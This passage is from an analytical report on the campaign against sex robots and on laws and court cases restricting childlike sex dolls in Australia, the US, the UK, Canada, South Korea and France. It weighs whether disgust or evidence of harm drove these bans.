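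Richardson replies that prostitution is exploitation, not work. She told FiLiA that calling it work invites the idea that machines could do it instead. Her reply answers the political complaint by rejecting its premise, but it leaves the factual one unanswered. A handful of quotations can show that some buyers think of women as things, but not that most do, and Hancock's evidence suggests that the proportion varies a great deal between street prostitution and webcamming.

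### The copy

Richardson took the claim that sex robots imitate prostitution from an opponent, David Levy. His book *Love and Sex with Robots* drew explicit parallels between paying prostitutes and buying robots.

Danaher and colleagues answer that Levy is only one pioneer and that no manufacturer has to follow him. The makers of Roxxxy advertised a personality setting called "Frigid Farah" that showed reluctance when the user made advances. Regulators could forbid that setting, and require every robot to give clear signals of consent, without banning sex robots. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist then at Goldsmiths in London, goes further in *In defence of sex machines* (2015). She shares Richardson's dislike of machines that men design for men, but sees no reason why a sex robot should have a sex, and told Broadly that it need not even look human.

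The campaigners reply that the market shows what these products are for. Richardson calls male dolls a token offering that mostly gay men buy. Charlotta Odlind, the campaign's manager in 2021, said that sellers give a doll a name, a life story and perhaps a sister, whereas nobody markets a vibrator as Derek who loves rugby. In *Building better sex robots*, Danaher largely concedes the point about current products, acknowledging that the leading makers concentrate on female models with exaggerated figures and that the robots' conversation tends to follow a pornographic script.

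The campaign describes most of what is on sale fairly well. But Richardson makes the stronger claim that a sex robot can exist only because society dehumanises women. The present market cannot establish that, because it doesn't show what else manufacturers could build.

### Demand for human bodies

The campaign's argument depends most on its causal claim, which has the least evidence. Supporters of sex robots often suggest that men would use them instead of paying for sex. Richardson replies in the position paper that dolls, vibrators and other substitutes have been available for years and prostitution has not declined. She adds that the share of men who said they had ever paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, while the internet was spreading.

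Neither point proves her claim. Prostitution could grow for other reasons and still be less common than it would be without substitutes. The survey figures show a correlation, but many things besides the internet changed in the 1990s. Danaher and colleagues add that a rise in prostitution will worry only people who already think prostitution is bad. A link to the mistreatment of women would be more persuasive, but they found that research on pornography and sexual violence had mixed results. Robots might encourage aggression or satisfy it, and in 2017 nobody knew which. They recommended research and close observation before any ban.

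When FiLiA's interviewer asked whether any research connected doll use with sex crimes, Richardson said that the campaign was "in the process of doing that research". She planned to interview women whose partners owned dolls, and asked listeners who had lived with such men to get in touch. Interviews like these could show that some women have suffered, but not how often this happens, because women with bad experiences are the most likely to respond.

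When asked what lawmakers could ban if a doll hurts no living creature, Richardson then said the harm was "buried in the very object itself". Danaher traces this style of argument to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who held that pornography is itself an act of subordinating women, as well as a cause of their subordination. Surveys of doll owners could in principle refute the claim that dolls make men treat women worse, but not the claim that a doll is degrading by its nature. Richardson's move from the first claim to the second changes the fourth premise from an empirical claim to a moral one.

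### From a wrong to a ban

Devlin published her reply within days of the launch. She called a ban shortsighted because the technology was in its infancy, which she saw as "a reason to shape it, not ban it". Designers could still change it, and researchers might find uses for it in therapy, including with sex offenders. She also thought the campaigners were trying to shut down discussion before it had begun.

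Danaher and colleagues dispute the comparison with killer robots. A ban on autonomous weapons would directly prevent machines from killing people, whereas a ban on sex robots would prevent harm only if owning one led people to mistreat others, and other measures might protect women better. They also note that clients routinely ignore the feelings of a masseuse or a carpenter, yet nobody proposes to abolish massage or carpentry. Bans also have drawbacks. After Canada's Supreme Court adopted a new obscenity test in *R v Butler*, mainstream pornography flourished while the authorities suppressed material for sexual minorities.

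The campaigners answer that waiting is dangerous. The signatories of the open letter complain that ministers tend to act after the damage has been done, and Odlind told FiLiA that she wished people had legislated on pornography before it moved online. This is a good reason to act early, but it supports early design rules, such as the consent signals that Danaher and colleagues suggest, as much as it supports abolition. To justify abolition, the campaigners would need to show that no design could be acceptable, and for that they rely on the claim that a sex robot is degrading in itself.

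### Equality or purity?

The campaign's stated values are humanity, connection, ethics, potential and love, and none of its five premises mentions disgust. Critics suspected other motives. Devlin warned against importing "prudishness" into robotics and told Broadly that the campaign "reeks of moral panic".

The language of revulsion appears around the campaign, though not in all the press coverage. The publication Broadly treated the subject as a joke. ITPro's *Campaign calls for ban of AI sex robots* was neutral, but it quoted Richardson telling the BBC that the ideas behind the robots were "very disturbing indeed". Bindel, a co-author of the interview study that Richardson cites, called the subjects of two books, Richardson's and one on pornography, "grotesque". Richardson told FiLiA that five years earlier people had seen dolls and the men who used them as "creepy and dysfunctional", and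 complained that the excitement about robots had since made dolls seem normal. She evidently regards the old stigma as useful, but it isn't necessarily her reason for objecting.

The range of things Richardson objects to is better evidence of whether disgust drives her argument than the adjectives she uses. If it did, a more attractive and familiar robot should bother her less. She argues that such a robot would be worse, because more men would accept it as a substitute for a woman. She also applies her principle to a product that few people find revolting. When an interviewer who also campaigns against prostitution defended vibrators, Richardson said that they turn sex into something private and mechanical, and that women should throw them away. This consistency is evidence against disgust as the basis of her position. It also suggests that her position rests partly on a view of what sex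 ought to be, which brings it closer to legal moralism than the language of harm implies.

Other opponents of sex robots object on grounds of purity, the idea that some sexual acts are degrading or unclean in themselves. In the Helsinki experiments, people who cared more about purity condemned sex with a robot more strongly. Danaher and colleagues expect social conservatives to support the campaign because they object to such sex as non-reproductive or self-indulgent, and note that this fits badly with the campaign's feminist aims. Danaher sees a precedent in the uneasy alliances between feminists and religious conservatives against pornography. Religious opposition has already appeared. In November 2015 the organisers of Levy's conference on love and sex with robots cancelled plans to hold it in Malaysia after the country's police chief said sex with robots was illegal there. In Houston,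 according to Hancock, Christian groups helped secure a ban on sex robot brothels.

The two groups agree about a female robot that a man buys, but would probably disagree about other cases. The campaign's goals cover only robots and dolls in the form of women and girls, whereas someone concerned with purity has no reason to exempt a male robot that a woman buys. Campaigners who regard prostitution as exploitation want to penalise the buyer, while someone who thinks the act itself is unclean might condemn the seller as well. The word "dignity" hides these differences, because a politician who backs a ban in its name might mean either a woman's equal standing or the proper use of the body.

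### Influence on the law

The campaign has influenced debate far more than law. Hancock, who is critical of its case, wrote in 2020 that Richardson's views had featured in nearly every ethical debate about sex robots. When the campaign launched, Hsu predicted that it might prompt useful discussion of inequality and exploitation, but that a blanket ban was unlikely. Adult dolls remain legal in the Western countries that Desbuleux and Fuss compared in 2024.

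The campaign's open letter mentions only one piece of legislation, the CREEPER Act, an American bill against childlike dolls that passed the House of Representatives but did not become law. The campaigners say they supported the bill in 2017 and 2018, but they don't claim to have written it or won the vote. Danaher and colleagues think it unlikely that the campaign caused the cancellation in Malaysia.

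Lawmakers have acted on childlike dolls, but the campaign is one of many voices on that issue, and lawmakers have other reasons to act. The British government now supports a bill that would make it a crime to make, sell or own one. The UK government's *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* justifies the bill by citing dolls that police have found while investigating suspected child abusers and monitoring registered sex offenders. It also calls the dolls "vile", which expresses revulsion more openly than anything in the campaign's position paper.

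## What do the bans prohibit, and how did lawmakers justify them?

Bans on childlike dolls usually pass with little opposition. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1443* (2025) passed the House 130–0 and the Senate 31–0. Legislators were also unanimous in Florida in 2019, according to Reason's *Florida Makes Possessing Child Sex Dolls a Felony*, and in Kentucky in 2024, according to the radio station WSON. In South Australia, both the government and the Labor opposition supported the Parliament's *Criminal Law Consolidation (Child-Like Sex Dolls Prohibition) Amendment Bill* in 2019, and nobody in the lower house spoke against it. Legislators who expect no resistance have little need to defend their reasons, which makes their motives harder to determine.

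### The laws compared

Six of the seven measures below are law. The seventh, the UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026), went through committee on 21 October 2026 and was still in the House of Commons in November. Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP, is sponsoring it with the government's support.

| Law | Prohibited object | Prohibited acts | Maximum penalty | Reason supporters gave |
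|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2019 | Three-dimensional doll that resembles a child and is meant for sexual use | Producing, disseminating, possessing | 10 years | Dolls desensitise users; customs checks miss some |
| Australia (Commonwealth), 2019 | Doll or similar object that resembles someone under 18 and is likely meant for sexual use | Possessing | 15 years | Combating child sexual exploitation |
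| Florida, 2019 (as first passed) | "Child-like sex doll", with no definition | Possessing, selling, distributing | Misdemeanour for a first possession offence; 15 years for repeated selling | Dolls lower abusers' inhibitions |
| Arizona, 2023 | Doll that resembles a child | Possessing, selling | Class 4 felony; class 2, which is more serious, if it resembles a real child | Dolls are a "gateway" to abuse |
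| Kentucky, 2024 | Anatomically correct doll, robot or body part with features like a minor's, meant for sexual use | Possessing, trafficking, importing, permitting or promoting use | Felony | Dolls reinforce and normalise sexual interest in children |
| Texas, 2025 | Obscene, anatomically correct doll or robot with a child's features, meant for sexual use | Possessing, possessing with intent to promote, promoting | 2, 10 and 20 years respectively | Dolls "train predators" and normalise abuse |
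| UK bill, 2026 | "Child-like sexual abuse doll" | Making, buying, selling, owning | 5 years | Police need a specific offence; dolls normalise abuse |

All seven bans would punish someone who keeps a doll at home and never sells it or shows it to anyone. South Australia's law also covers someone who makes a doll for personal use. The state's Attorney-General, Vickie Chapman, told the house that such a person would commit two offences, producing the doll and possessing it.

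The punishments differ far more than the offences do, and some are hard to reconcile with related laws. In the South Australian debate, Jayne Stinson, who led for Labor, read out the existing penalties for child exploitation material, which included up to five years in prison for a first basic offence of possession. The new maximum for possessing a doll was ten years, so a doll owner could face a longer sentence than someone caught for the first time with images of a real child's abuse. Stinson said the ten-year penalty for making and distributing dolls was consistent with existing law but did not comment on the mismatch for possession.

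Texas law also presumes that anyone with two or more dolls intends to promote them, which raises the maximum sentence from two years to ten. Kentucky has a similar presumption for anyone with more than one. The state defends it in the *Attorney General's Response to the Defendant's Constitutional Challenge* by comparing it to a rule about growing 25 or more marijuana plants. It argues that the presumption only helps a judge decide whether there is enough evidence for a jury to consider, and that the jury should never hear of it. That limit makes the rule fairer to defendants, but the comparison is weak, because 25 plants are more than most people would grow for themselves, while owning a second doll is little evidence of being a dealer.

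### What remains legal

The Texas and Kentucky definitions both mention robots, but only robots that resemble children. None of the seven measures covers a robot that resembles an adult. Some American states have restricted sexual devices in general, and the Kentucky brief describes two federal appeals in which courts disagreed about whether states may do this. In *Williams v. Morgan* (2007), one court accepted public morality as a sufficient reason to prohibit the sale of such devices. In *Reliable Consultants v. Earle* (2008), another rejected that reason when Texas offered it, because the ban burdened private, consensual conduct.

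These rulings give lawyers a strong incentive to defend a doll ban by citing harm, whatever the legislators' reasons for passing it. Kentucky's lawyers are careful to say that prohibiting childlike dolls "isn't simply about morality".

Houston is the main exception to the tolerance of adult products. In October 2018, after a Canadian company announced plans for a shop where customers could try out sex dolls, the city council amended its rules on adult businesses to forbid sex with humanlike devices on the premises. People could still buy a doll and take it home, so the rule regulated a type of business, much as cities regulate strip clubs. Christian groups had campaigned for it, but a council could also support it for ordinary reasons, such as hygiene or the character of a neighbourhood.

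### The CREEPER Act

The United States has no federal ban like Australia's. The best-known attempt is the Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots (CREEPER) Act. Its 2017 version targeted the import and transport of childlike dolls. It would also have had Congress find that the dolls lead to rape and teach rapists to overcome resistance. Bob Goodlatte, a Republican congressman from Virginia, said that the dolls desensitise a user, "causing him to engage in sicker and sicker behavior". The House passed the bill in June 2018, but, as Reason notes, the Senate never voted on it.

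Representative Vernon Buchanan introduced a new version on 11 February 2025. According to a summary on the legislative site Congress.wiki, the bill would ban selling and distributing dolls, as well as possessing them in many cases involving interstate trade, and would add them to the federal obscenity statute. The site lists no progress on the bill since its introduction. The bill's definitions are vague and could lead to inconsistent enforcement, according to the same summary.

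State legislatures have meanwhile acted on their own. An article from Voice Media Group on the Texas bill lists Louisiana, Wisconsin and Washington among the states with recent bans.

### When is a doll childlike?

A doll has no age, so lawmakers need another way to define which dolls each law covers. Most laws combine a test of appearance with a test of purpose. The purpose test is the easier of the two, and it excludes ordinary toys, shop mannequins and the dolls that interviewers use to help children describe abuse.

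Appearance is harder to define. In Texas, the test is whether the doll has "the features of a child". In Kentucky, it is whether the doll has features that are, or resemble, those of a minor, and a separate body part counts as a doll. The Commonwealth offence depends on whether the object resembles a person who is, or appears to be, under 18. Moller's *H. F. No. 3871* (2026), a Minnesota bill, relies instead on intent, covering features "intended to depict or resemble a minor". It would also raise the penalty if the doll depicts a child under 14, so a court might have to estimate the age a doll depicts to within a year or two. Florida's 2019 law, according to Reason, did not define the term.

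Most people would agree on how to classify a doll that plainly looks like a small child. Disputes arise over dolls that could pass for either 16 or 20, since many 17-year-olds look like adults and many adults are short or slight. None of these tests mentions height, proportions or any other feature that a buyer could check.

The Texas ban applies only if the doll is also obscene, probably to protect the law from a free-speech challenge. Under the US Supreme Court's usual test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value. This condition narrows the law, but it also makes the crime depend partly on what the jury finds offensive, so the revulsion that lawmakers may have felt has a formal role at trial.

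A Kentucky defendant challenged that state's definition in February 2026. Ladd (2026) reported in *KY man challenges constitutionality of child sex doll ban. AG pushes back* that police had searched his home and found homemade dolls that they believed resembled children and images that they alleged were computer-generated child pornography. His lawyer argued that the statute does not distinguish a minor's features from an adult's, so a doll that some people take for a child might represent a petite woman. American courts can strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what is illegal or if it invites arbitrary enforcement.

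The Kentucky Attorney General argued that words a statute leaves undefined have their everyday meaning, and that the requirement of sexual purpose excludes the baby dolls and Barbies the defence had mentioned. The Attorney General also argued that a person whose conduct the law clearly covers cannot challenge it because it might be unclear when applied to someone else. In October a Union County judge rejected the challenge, as Ladd reported in *Court upholds Kentucky's ban on child sex dolls after constitutional challenge* (2026), but a trial court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

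The Attorney General's answers deal well with toys but offer little help to someone who wants to buy a legal adult doll. A story from the South Australian debate suggests that such buyers exist. Paula Luethen, a government member, said that a constituent shopping for a sex doll for an adult party had struggled to find one that was not childlike. She meant to show how common childlike dolls were, but if she was right, the law may cover many dolls that their makers and owners consider adult.

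### The reasons lawmakers gave

Lawmakers and their allies expressed revulsion nearly everywhere. Chapman called the dolls "abhorrent", and Stinson gave discouraging "deviancy" as the first of her three reasons for a ban. Quang Nguyen, the Arizona sponsor, said his mind could not "even go there" when it came to sex with such a doll, according to Ryan's *Hobbs signs into law a ban on child sex dolls*. A Texas representative wrote of "HORRIFIC devices". The UK government used the strongest language in an official document. Its September 2026 announcement calls the dolls "vile" and "depraved" and quotes the safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, on the "sick trade" in them.

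Opponents of a ban can also find the dolls disgusting. Shortly before the South Australian vote, Jeremy Malcolm, the director of the Prostasia Foundation, an American child protection group, wrote to ask for a delay. He called the dolls "creepy and disgusting to contemplate" but thought they might prevent abuse. The idea that using a doll replaces real abuse, and so makes it less likely, is called the substitution hypothesis. Malcolm's disgust didn't determine his view of the law, so a legislator's disgust is not enough to explain a vote.

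The most common claim about harm was that using the dolls would lead people to abuse children. Lauren Book, who sponsored the Florida law, argued that the dolls, like child pornography, lower abusers' inhibitions. Nguyen said they could be "a gateway". In South Australia the energy minister, Dan van Holst Pellekaan, found it hard to believe that someone attracted to children would have the self-control to stop at a doll. Kentucky's brief lists the most dangers. It contends that dolls help a potential abuser overcome his fears, let him practise, and increase his desire to abuse a real child, and that he could show one to a child to make sex with adults seem normal. Unlike the others, this last danger requires no change in the owner's desires, since a person who already means to abuse a child could use the doll as a tool.

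Others were concerned about what society would come to accept. Stephanie Dietz, who sponsored the Kentucky bill, told Ladd that the dolls "normalize and reinforce harmful sexual interests toward minors". The British charity Barnardo's made much the same point in support of the UK bill. Stinson's other two reasons were that parliament could use a ban to tell the community what it thinks of child exploitation and to tell children that they are valued. A study of doll owners could not refute either reason. Both depend on people hearing about the new law, though, and when Stinson asked how the state would publicise it, Chapman knew of no plan beyond the usual electronic notices.

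The last argument is that a ban helps the police. The UK government points out that officers who find a doll have no specific offence with which to charge its owner or maker. General laws on abuse material might not be enough, because courts elsewhere had disagreed about whether they cover dolls. A New South Wales judge ruled that a doll could count as child abuse material, and a man went to prison in 2016 for possessing one. In Kentucky, before the ban, a judge dismissed a similar charge because no actual child was involved, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Porn charge dropped against Kentucky man who bought sex dolls*.

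This argument is stronger than it looks because it can hold even if dolls don't cause any abuse. If doll owners are more likely than other people to be dangerous, finding a doll gives police a reason to act. But this supports a search or an investigation more directly than it supports prison for ownership alone. The argument also depends on how many owners are no danger to anyone, which police have little opportunity to learn because they mostly meet owners they already suspect of something.

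### What evidence they had

The South Australian members knew more about the state of the research than most. In March 2019 the Australian Institute of Criminology, a federal research body, had published a report on childlike dolls. The institute described the evidence as "very weak", with "almost no studies" of the effects of doll use, but thought it reasonable to suppose that the dolls might desensitise users to the harm of abuse. Chapman told the house both points. Stinson conceded that there was little evidence either way on whether dolls lead to offences. Luethen acknowledged "the absence of conclusive research" but said the bill should pass quickly anyway.

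Luethen also cited a 2007 study by Howitt and Sheldon, which found that people convicted over abuse images were more likely than people who had abused a child in person to see children as sexual beings. She took this to mean that fantasy encourages such beliefs. That may well be true, but the finding does not fit well with the claim that the beliefs then lead to abuse, since the people who had committed abuse were less likely to hold them.

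Malcolm asked parliament to wait until researchers knew whether dolls increase or reduce offending. Chapman read much of his email aloud, along with a press release claiming that dolls could help some adolescents with special needs, but she refused to wait. She said the government would "have a look" if future research showed a therapeutic benefit, but warned later in the debate that the threshold would be very high.

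Jeremy Murrell, who works on exploitation cases in the Kentucky Attorney General's office, told state legislators in January 2024 that people who use these dolls later abuse children in person, unless they have already done so. The exception weakens the claim, because a doll can't have caused abuse that its owner committed before buying it.

The defendant in the Kentucky case complained that the legislature had made no findings about harm. The Kentucky Attorney General replied that it didn't have to. When a law does not burden a fundamental right, American courts require only that it be rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, and a law can pass that test without "scientific studies or empirical data". Speech has much stronger protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on realistic sexual images made without any real child,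 and found the alleged danger to children too remote to justify it. Kentucky's lawyers concede that they allege similar harms, but argue that a doll is a device and not speech. On that view, the state needs less evidence to imprison someone for a doll than for a picture of an imaginary child.

The Texas act is about a page long and contains no findings, review date or provision for research. In Arizona, Ryan reported that researchers still disagreed about whether the dolls encourage abuse or prevent it. The UK government cited no study in its 2026 announcement. In that announcement, the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that "no comprehensive evidence" shows that dolls prevent abuse, and that using them could desensitise adults. Both statements may be true, but the charity held the claimed benefit to a higher standard of evidence than the possible harm. Some imbalance is defensible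 because the danger is so grave, but anyone who defends it on those grounds should still want to know whether the dolls encourage or prevent abuse.

### Applying the five signs

Officials often expressed revulsion, but the sign also requires that they say little about who gets hurt. Nearly all of these speakers named children as the victims and described some way they could be harmed. Nguyen came closest to expressing revulsion alone, but he also made the gateway claim.

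South Australian legislators had a serious report and quoted its caveats, while Kentucky legislators heard a causal claim that nobody had tested. Kentucky later defended its law by arguing that it needed no findings. There is therefore more reason to suspect that disgust motivated the ban in Kentucky, though haste or deference to the police would have left the same record.

Whether the rules follow resemblance or risk depends on which risk lawmakers had in mind. Arizona's higher penalty for a doll that looks like a real child fits a concern about harm, because that child could suffer from learning of it. South Australia's treatment of homemade dolls fits that concern less well. Luethen objected that buying a doll signals demand and turns children into a commodity, but someone who makes their own doll has not bought one. The ten-year maximum for possession is even harder to explain by risk,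 since a doll, unlike images of real abuse, may not have a victim.

Few of these legislatures seem to have looked for a milder rule. South Australia rejected a delay, and Malcolm's group had also proposed self-regulation by sellers. Texas offers a defence only to people who have a doll for law enforcement purposes, so a clinician who wanted to test one in treatment would commit a felony. A treatment exemption isn't difficult to write, and Moller's bill includes one for physicians, psychologists and social workers in a genuine treatment programme. Britain did better by starting with a milder rule. It banned the import and sale of childlike dolls years before it considered punishing possession.

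We cannot yet tell from these debates alone whether support for the bans would survive contrary evidence, because in 2019 almost none existed. The best indication came from Chapman, who recalled an old argument that photographs of children might satisfy people who would otherwise abuse a child, and said that it failed "on all conscionable standards". Her main reason was that photographs exploit the children in them, which is true but does not apply to a doll that is not modelled on a real child. If she would also reject as unconscionable a doll that protected children, her objection is moral and need not come from disgust.

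## How have customs officers and courts treated imported dolls?

Customs officers were seizing sex dolls decades before Australia and the American states banned childlike ones. Many dolls come from abroad, and an officer can open a parcel at an airport far more easily than police can search a home. Officers also already had laws to use. Section 42 of Britain's Customs Consolidation Act 1876 bans importing "indecent or obscene" articles, and South Korea's Customs Act does the same for goods that harm public morals. Neither law requires an official to find that an item would hurt anyone. According to LexBlog, South Korean customs can stop goods on moral grounds without substantiating the danger.

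In British law, disgust comes close to being the test. *Sex Dolls*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, gives the ordinary meaning of "indecent" as "shocking, disgusting and revolting", a phrase from the judge Lord Reid. In customs law, "obscene" also has its ordinary meaning, which includes "repulsive", "filthy" and "loathsome", according to *R v Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate, ex parte Noncyp Ltd* (1988), a Court of Appeal case about books imported by a gay bookshop in London.

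The law on publishing inside Britain is narrower. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, an article is obscene only if it tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience, and a publisher can argue that it serves science, literature or art. The bookshop wanted to use that defence, but a magistrate refused to allow it and the Divisional Court upheld the refusal.

### Conegate and the test of consistency

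In the early 1980s a company called Conegate imported several consignments from West Germany. Customs officers opened them at the airport and found inflatable adult dolls and other erotic goods, which they judged indecent or obscene. A magistrates' court ordered Conegate to forfeit the goods, and a Crown Court upheld the order. Conegate appealed to the High Court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether the seizure broke the treaty of the European Economic Community. The treaty prohibited members from restricting imports from one another, except to protect public morality.

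British customs could rely on *Regina v Maurice Donald Henn and John Frederick Ernest Darby*, a 1979 case about imported pornography in which the European court had allowed each member state to decide what public morality required by "its own scale of values". Without challenging that principle, Conegate argued that Britain was not applying its own values, because anyone could lawfully make such dolls there. Sellers could not send the dolls by post or display them in public, and in some areas they needed a licensed shop, but otherwise they could sell them to adults.

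The British government replied that Scotland and the Isle of Man had stricter laws than England, and that a country with a single customs system had to follow its strictest rules. It also argued that British law as a whole was strict about indecent goods and had recently become stricter, and that nobody in Britain made comparable dolls.

The European Court of Justice rejected all three in *Conegate Limited v HM Customs & Excise* (1986). It held that a state can't use public morality to keep out goods that people may freely make at home and sell subject only to limits like these. Britain could still decide for itself that the dolls were indecent, but it could not treat the offence they caused as serious enough to justify blocking trade unless it also took serious and effective measures against the same goods at home. It did not need an identical ban in every region, as long as its laws together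 amounted to a ban in substance. The lack of British manufacturers made no difference, since a company could lawfully start making the dolls at any time.

The same reasoning would defeat a claim about harm. If an inflatable doll made in Germany is dangerous, the same doll made in Britain would be equally dangerous, so a government that stops only the German one needs some other reason. Protecting domestic manufacturers could not have been Britain's reason, because it had no doll makers.

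Several members of the House of Lords were furious. Lord Denning, a retired judge, asked whether British courts could "cock a snook at the European Court", according to Hansard's *HL Deb 03 June 1986 vol 475 cc702-4* (1986). The minister, Lord Young, replied that the dolls were indecent but not obscene, and that shops could legally sell them. The government then went further than the court required and decided to apply domestic standards to imports from outside the Community as well, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 1986 vol 102 c472W* (1986). In practice, a finding that goods were "shocking, disgusting and revolting" was no longer enough to keep them out if British shops could sell them.

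But the ruling does not stop a state from acting on disgust if it does so consistently. Lord Nugent suggested banning the manufacture of the dolls in Britain, which would have satisfied the court without any proof that they were harmful. Only the Countess of Mar raised the dolls' effects. She asked whether it was not better for men to use rubber dolls in private than to rape women, an early version of the substitution hypothesis. Lord Young said he was "not sure that I can see the connection".

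### Childlike dolls in the English courts

In 2017 British prosecutors began using the 1876 Act against people who imported childlike dolls. The Conversation describes a successful prosecution at Chester Crown Court that June. David Turner, a 72-year-old former school governor from Kent, was the first defendant to contest whether such a doll was obscene.

In November 2016 officers at Stansted Airport intercepted a doll sent to Turner from China in a parcel labelled as a mannequin, according to the National Crime Agency's *Ex-school governor and church warden jailed*. Police found other dolls at his home, and prosecutors charged him over one of them. Turner admitted importing it, but his lawyers argued that the ban on obscene imports did not cover it. Judge Simon James disagreed, saying that "any right-thinking person" would find the doll obscene, as BBC News' *Child sex doll an obscene item,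 judge rules* reported in July 2017.

Few people would dispute the conclusion, but the phrase is a poor test because it lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees as not right-thinking. In that remark, the judge also doesn't identify anyone the doll might hurt.

Turner also admitted possessing more than 34,000 indecent images of children. In September the judge gave him eight months for the doll and eight for the images, according to BBC News' *Ex-school governor who imported child sex doll is jailed*. The two terms were equal even though the images recorded the abuse of real children.

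The Crown Prosecution Service published its guidance on childlike dolls in 2019. Prosecutors must now use the narrower definition of obscenity from the 1959 Act even for imports, which means arguing that a doll tends to deprave or corrupt. This works differently from a harm test, despite the wording. The service considers the evidence on whether dolls encourage or discourage abuse "inconclusive" and tells prosecutors not to assume either. Expert evidence on the question is inadmissible. Prosecutors are to consider instead how the doll would be used and whether it plainly resembles a child, and the jury decides by looking at the doll.

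Danger matters more when prosecutors decide whom to charge. They may not use a suspect's other material, such as abuse images, to prove that an imported doll is obscene. But they may treat it as a reason to prosecute, and its absence counts against prosecution. The guidance also quotes the Court of Appeal's remark in *R v Dobson* (2017) that people who only use dolls in private may be in a different position from those who sustain the market in abuse images.

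Importers may also escape conviction because prosecutors have to prove that they knew the import was prohibited or restricted. According to the guidance, many buyers may not know this, since owning a childlike doll is legal in England and Wales. The bill now before Parliament would make possession a crime.

### An acquittal in Canada

Canadian prosecutors used the law against child pornography to charge Kenneth Harrisson, a Newfoundland man who had ordered a doll from Japan. The case lasted six years. In May 2019 Judge Mark Pike accepted an expert's testimony that the doll depicted a child and ruled that it was child pornography. Harrisson said he had bought it to fill the void left by an infant son who had died in the 1980s. The judge called this explanation incredible but found him not guilty, VOCM (2019) reported.

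Since the judge had ruled against Harrisson on the doll, the acquittal must have depended on what prosecutors could prove about him. A buyer often sees only a photograph and a seller's description before the parcel arrives, so proving what he meant to order can be harder than classifying the doll that arrived. The Canadian court heard an expert on whether the doll looked like a child, but English prosecutors are not allowed to call one.

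### South Korea's long dispute

In 2017, South Korean customs officers at Incheon confiscated a 159 cm, 35 kg adult doll as a "morally degrading" item. The importer sued and lost in the first court, which thought such dolls degraded human dignity. *Court allows import of life-size sex dolls* (Jung, 2019) reports that the Seoul High Court reversed the decision in early 2019, reasoning that people use dolls in private and that the law should treat them differently from pornography. Jung also notes that no law restricted domestic doll makers, so customs could be accused of the same inconsistency as Britain in 1986.

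The Supreme Court upheld the decision that June, reasoning that the state should interfere as little as possible in private life (Jung (2019), *Top court lifts ban on import of life-size sex dolls*). Opponents protested in central Seoul in September. Customs kept withholding clearance from adult dolls, and more importers sued. Asia Economy's *Court* reported that in July 2021 the Seoul Administrative Court ruled that clearance should depend on the purpose and setting of a doll's use, and that officials had not properly investigated either.

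Customs fared better in court with childlike dolls. On 25 November 2021 the Supreme Court overturned a judgment in favour of an importer and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court. The doll was 148 cm long and weighed 17 kg, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's judgment 2021Du46414 (2021), only 11 cm shorter than the adult doll from 2017. The judges looked at its size, shape, material, function and use. They held that customs could treat a doll as harmful to public morals if it realistically imitated the body of a girl under 16, and compared such dolls to material that sexually exploits children (Asia Economy's *Are Adult Real Dolls Acceptable?*).

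*Minors' Real Dolls Are Prohibited from Import*, by Baek, reports that the court gave a moral reason and also said the dolls increased the risk of sexual crimes. In a later case about abuse images, the Supreme Court of Korea cited a doll ruling from the same day when it explained why the law must strictly control the sexual objectification of children. It said it was hard to deny that repeated exposure to abuse images could lead to crimes against children. This reasoning reverses the burden of proof for the escalation hypothesis by accepting the risk until someone disproves it. Such caution is easier to defend for children than for adults, but it does not establish that dolls have this effect.

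South Korean customs began clearing dolls of separate body parts in mid-2022. On 26 December, three and a half years after the Supreme Court's ruling, it announced that it would also admit full-body adult dolls. Childlike dolls remained banned. According to DW's *South Korea* (2022), officers would judge whether a doll was childlike by its overall appearance, height, weight, face and voice. The list gives buyers more guidance than most of the American statutes do, but officers still decide borderline cases. Voice would matter mainly for sex robots, since ordinary dolls have none.

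The last of the old disputes, brought by an importer whose adult dolls were stopped by officials at Gimpo Airport in 2020, reached the Supreme Court in 2026. The court again held that a blanket ban was unlawful and that officials must consider a doll's intended use and user, not only its appearance (Asia Economy's *Supreme Court*). Restrictions on childlike dolls remained in place.

The Korea Customs Service kept blocking adult dolls long after it had lost in court. This is consistent with disgust, but the agency also had no statute that told it which dolls to admit. Jang, in *Korea Customs Service's Real Doll Import Holds Increase 24-Fold in 4 Years*, describes an agency with mounting legal costs and no clear rules for dolls. An official who fears blame for admitting the wrong doll may prefer to let a court decide, whatever he feels about the doll.

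### France and Shein

Online marketplaces have moved part of the dispute away from the border, because officials can act against a site that lists a foreign seller's dolls before any are shipped. In November 2025, after France's consumer watchdog reported that the Chinese retailer Shein was offering childlike dolls, the French state asked a Paris court to block the whole site for three months. The state also complained about banned weapons and medicines.

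On 19 December, the court refused to block Shein's site. Blocman (2026), in *Court ruling on the sale of childlike sex dolls on Shein*, explains that the judges had to decide whether there was serious harm and, if so, whether blocking was proportionate. They found serious harm because French criminal law prohibited the products and selling them clearly endangered public order, the protection of minors, or health and safety. But they found that blocking the whole site would be "manifestly disproportionate", since Shein had removed the products within 24 hours and suspended its marketplace, and the site sold hundreds of thousands of other items, mostly clothes.

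The judges did impose a narrower order, which barred Shein from resuming sales of sexual products that might count as pornography until it had a real age check, instead of a button users clicked to declare they were over 18. Shein would have to pay €10,000 for each breach.

The government appealed and narrowed its demand from the whole site to the marketplace, where outside sellers list their goods. On 19 March 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected that too, because the harm behind the state's action "no longer existed", CTV News reported. The court kept the order on age checks. The consumer regulator had found illicit goods on AliExpress, Amazon, eBay, Joom and Temu as well as Shein, according to the Irish Examiner's *Shein's childlike sex dolls*.

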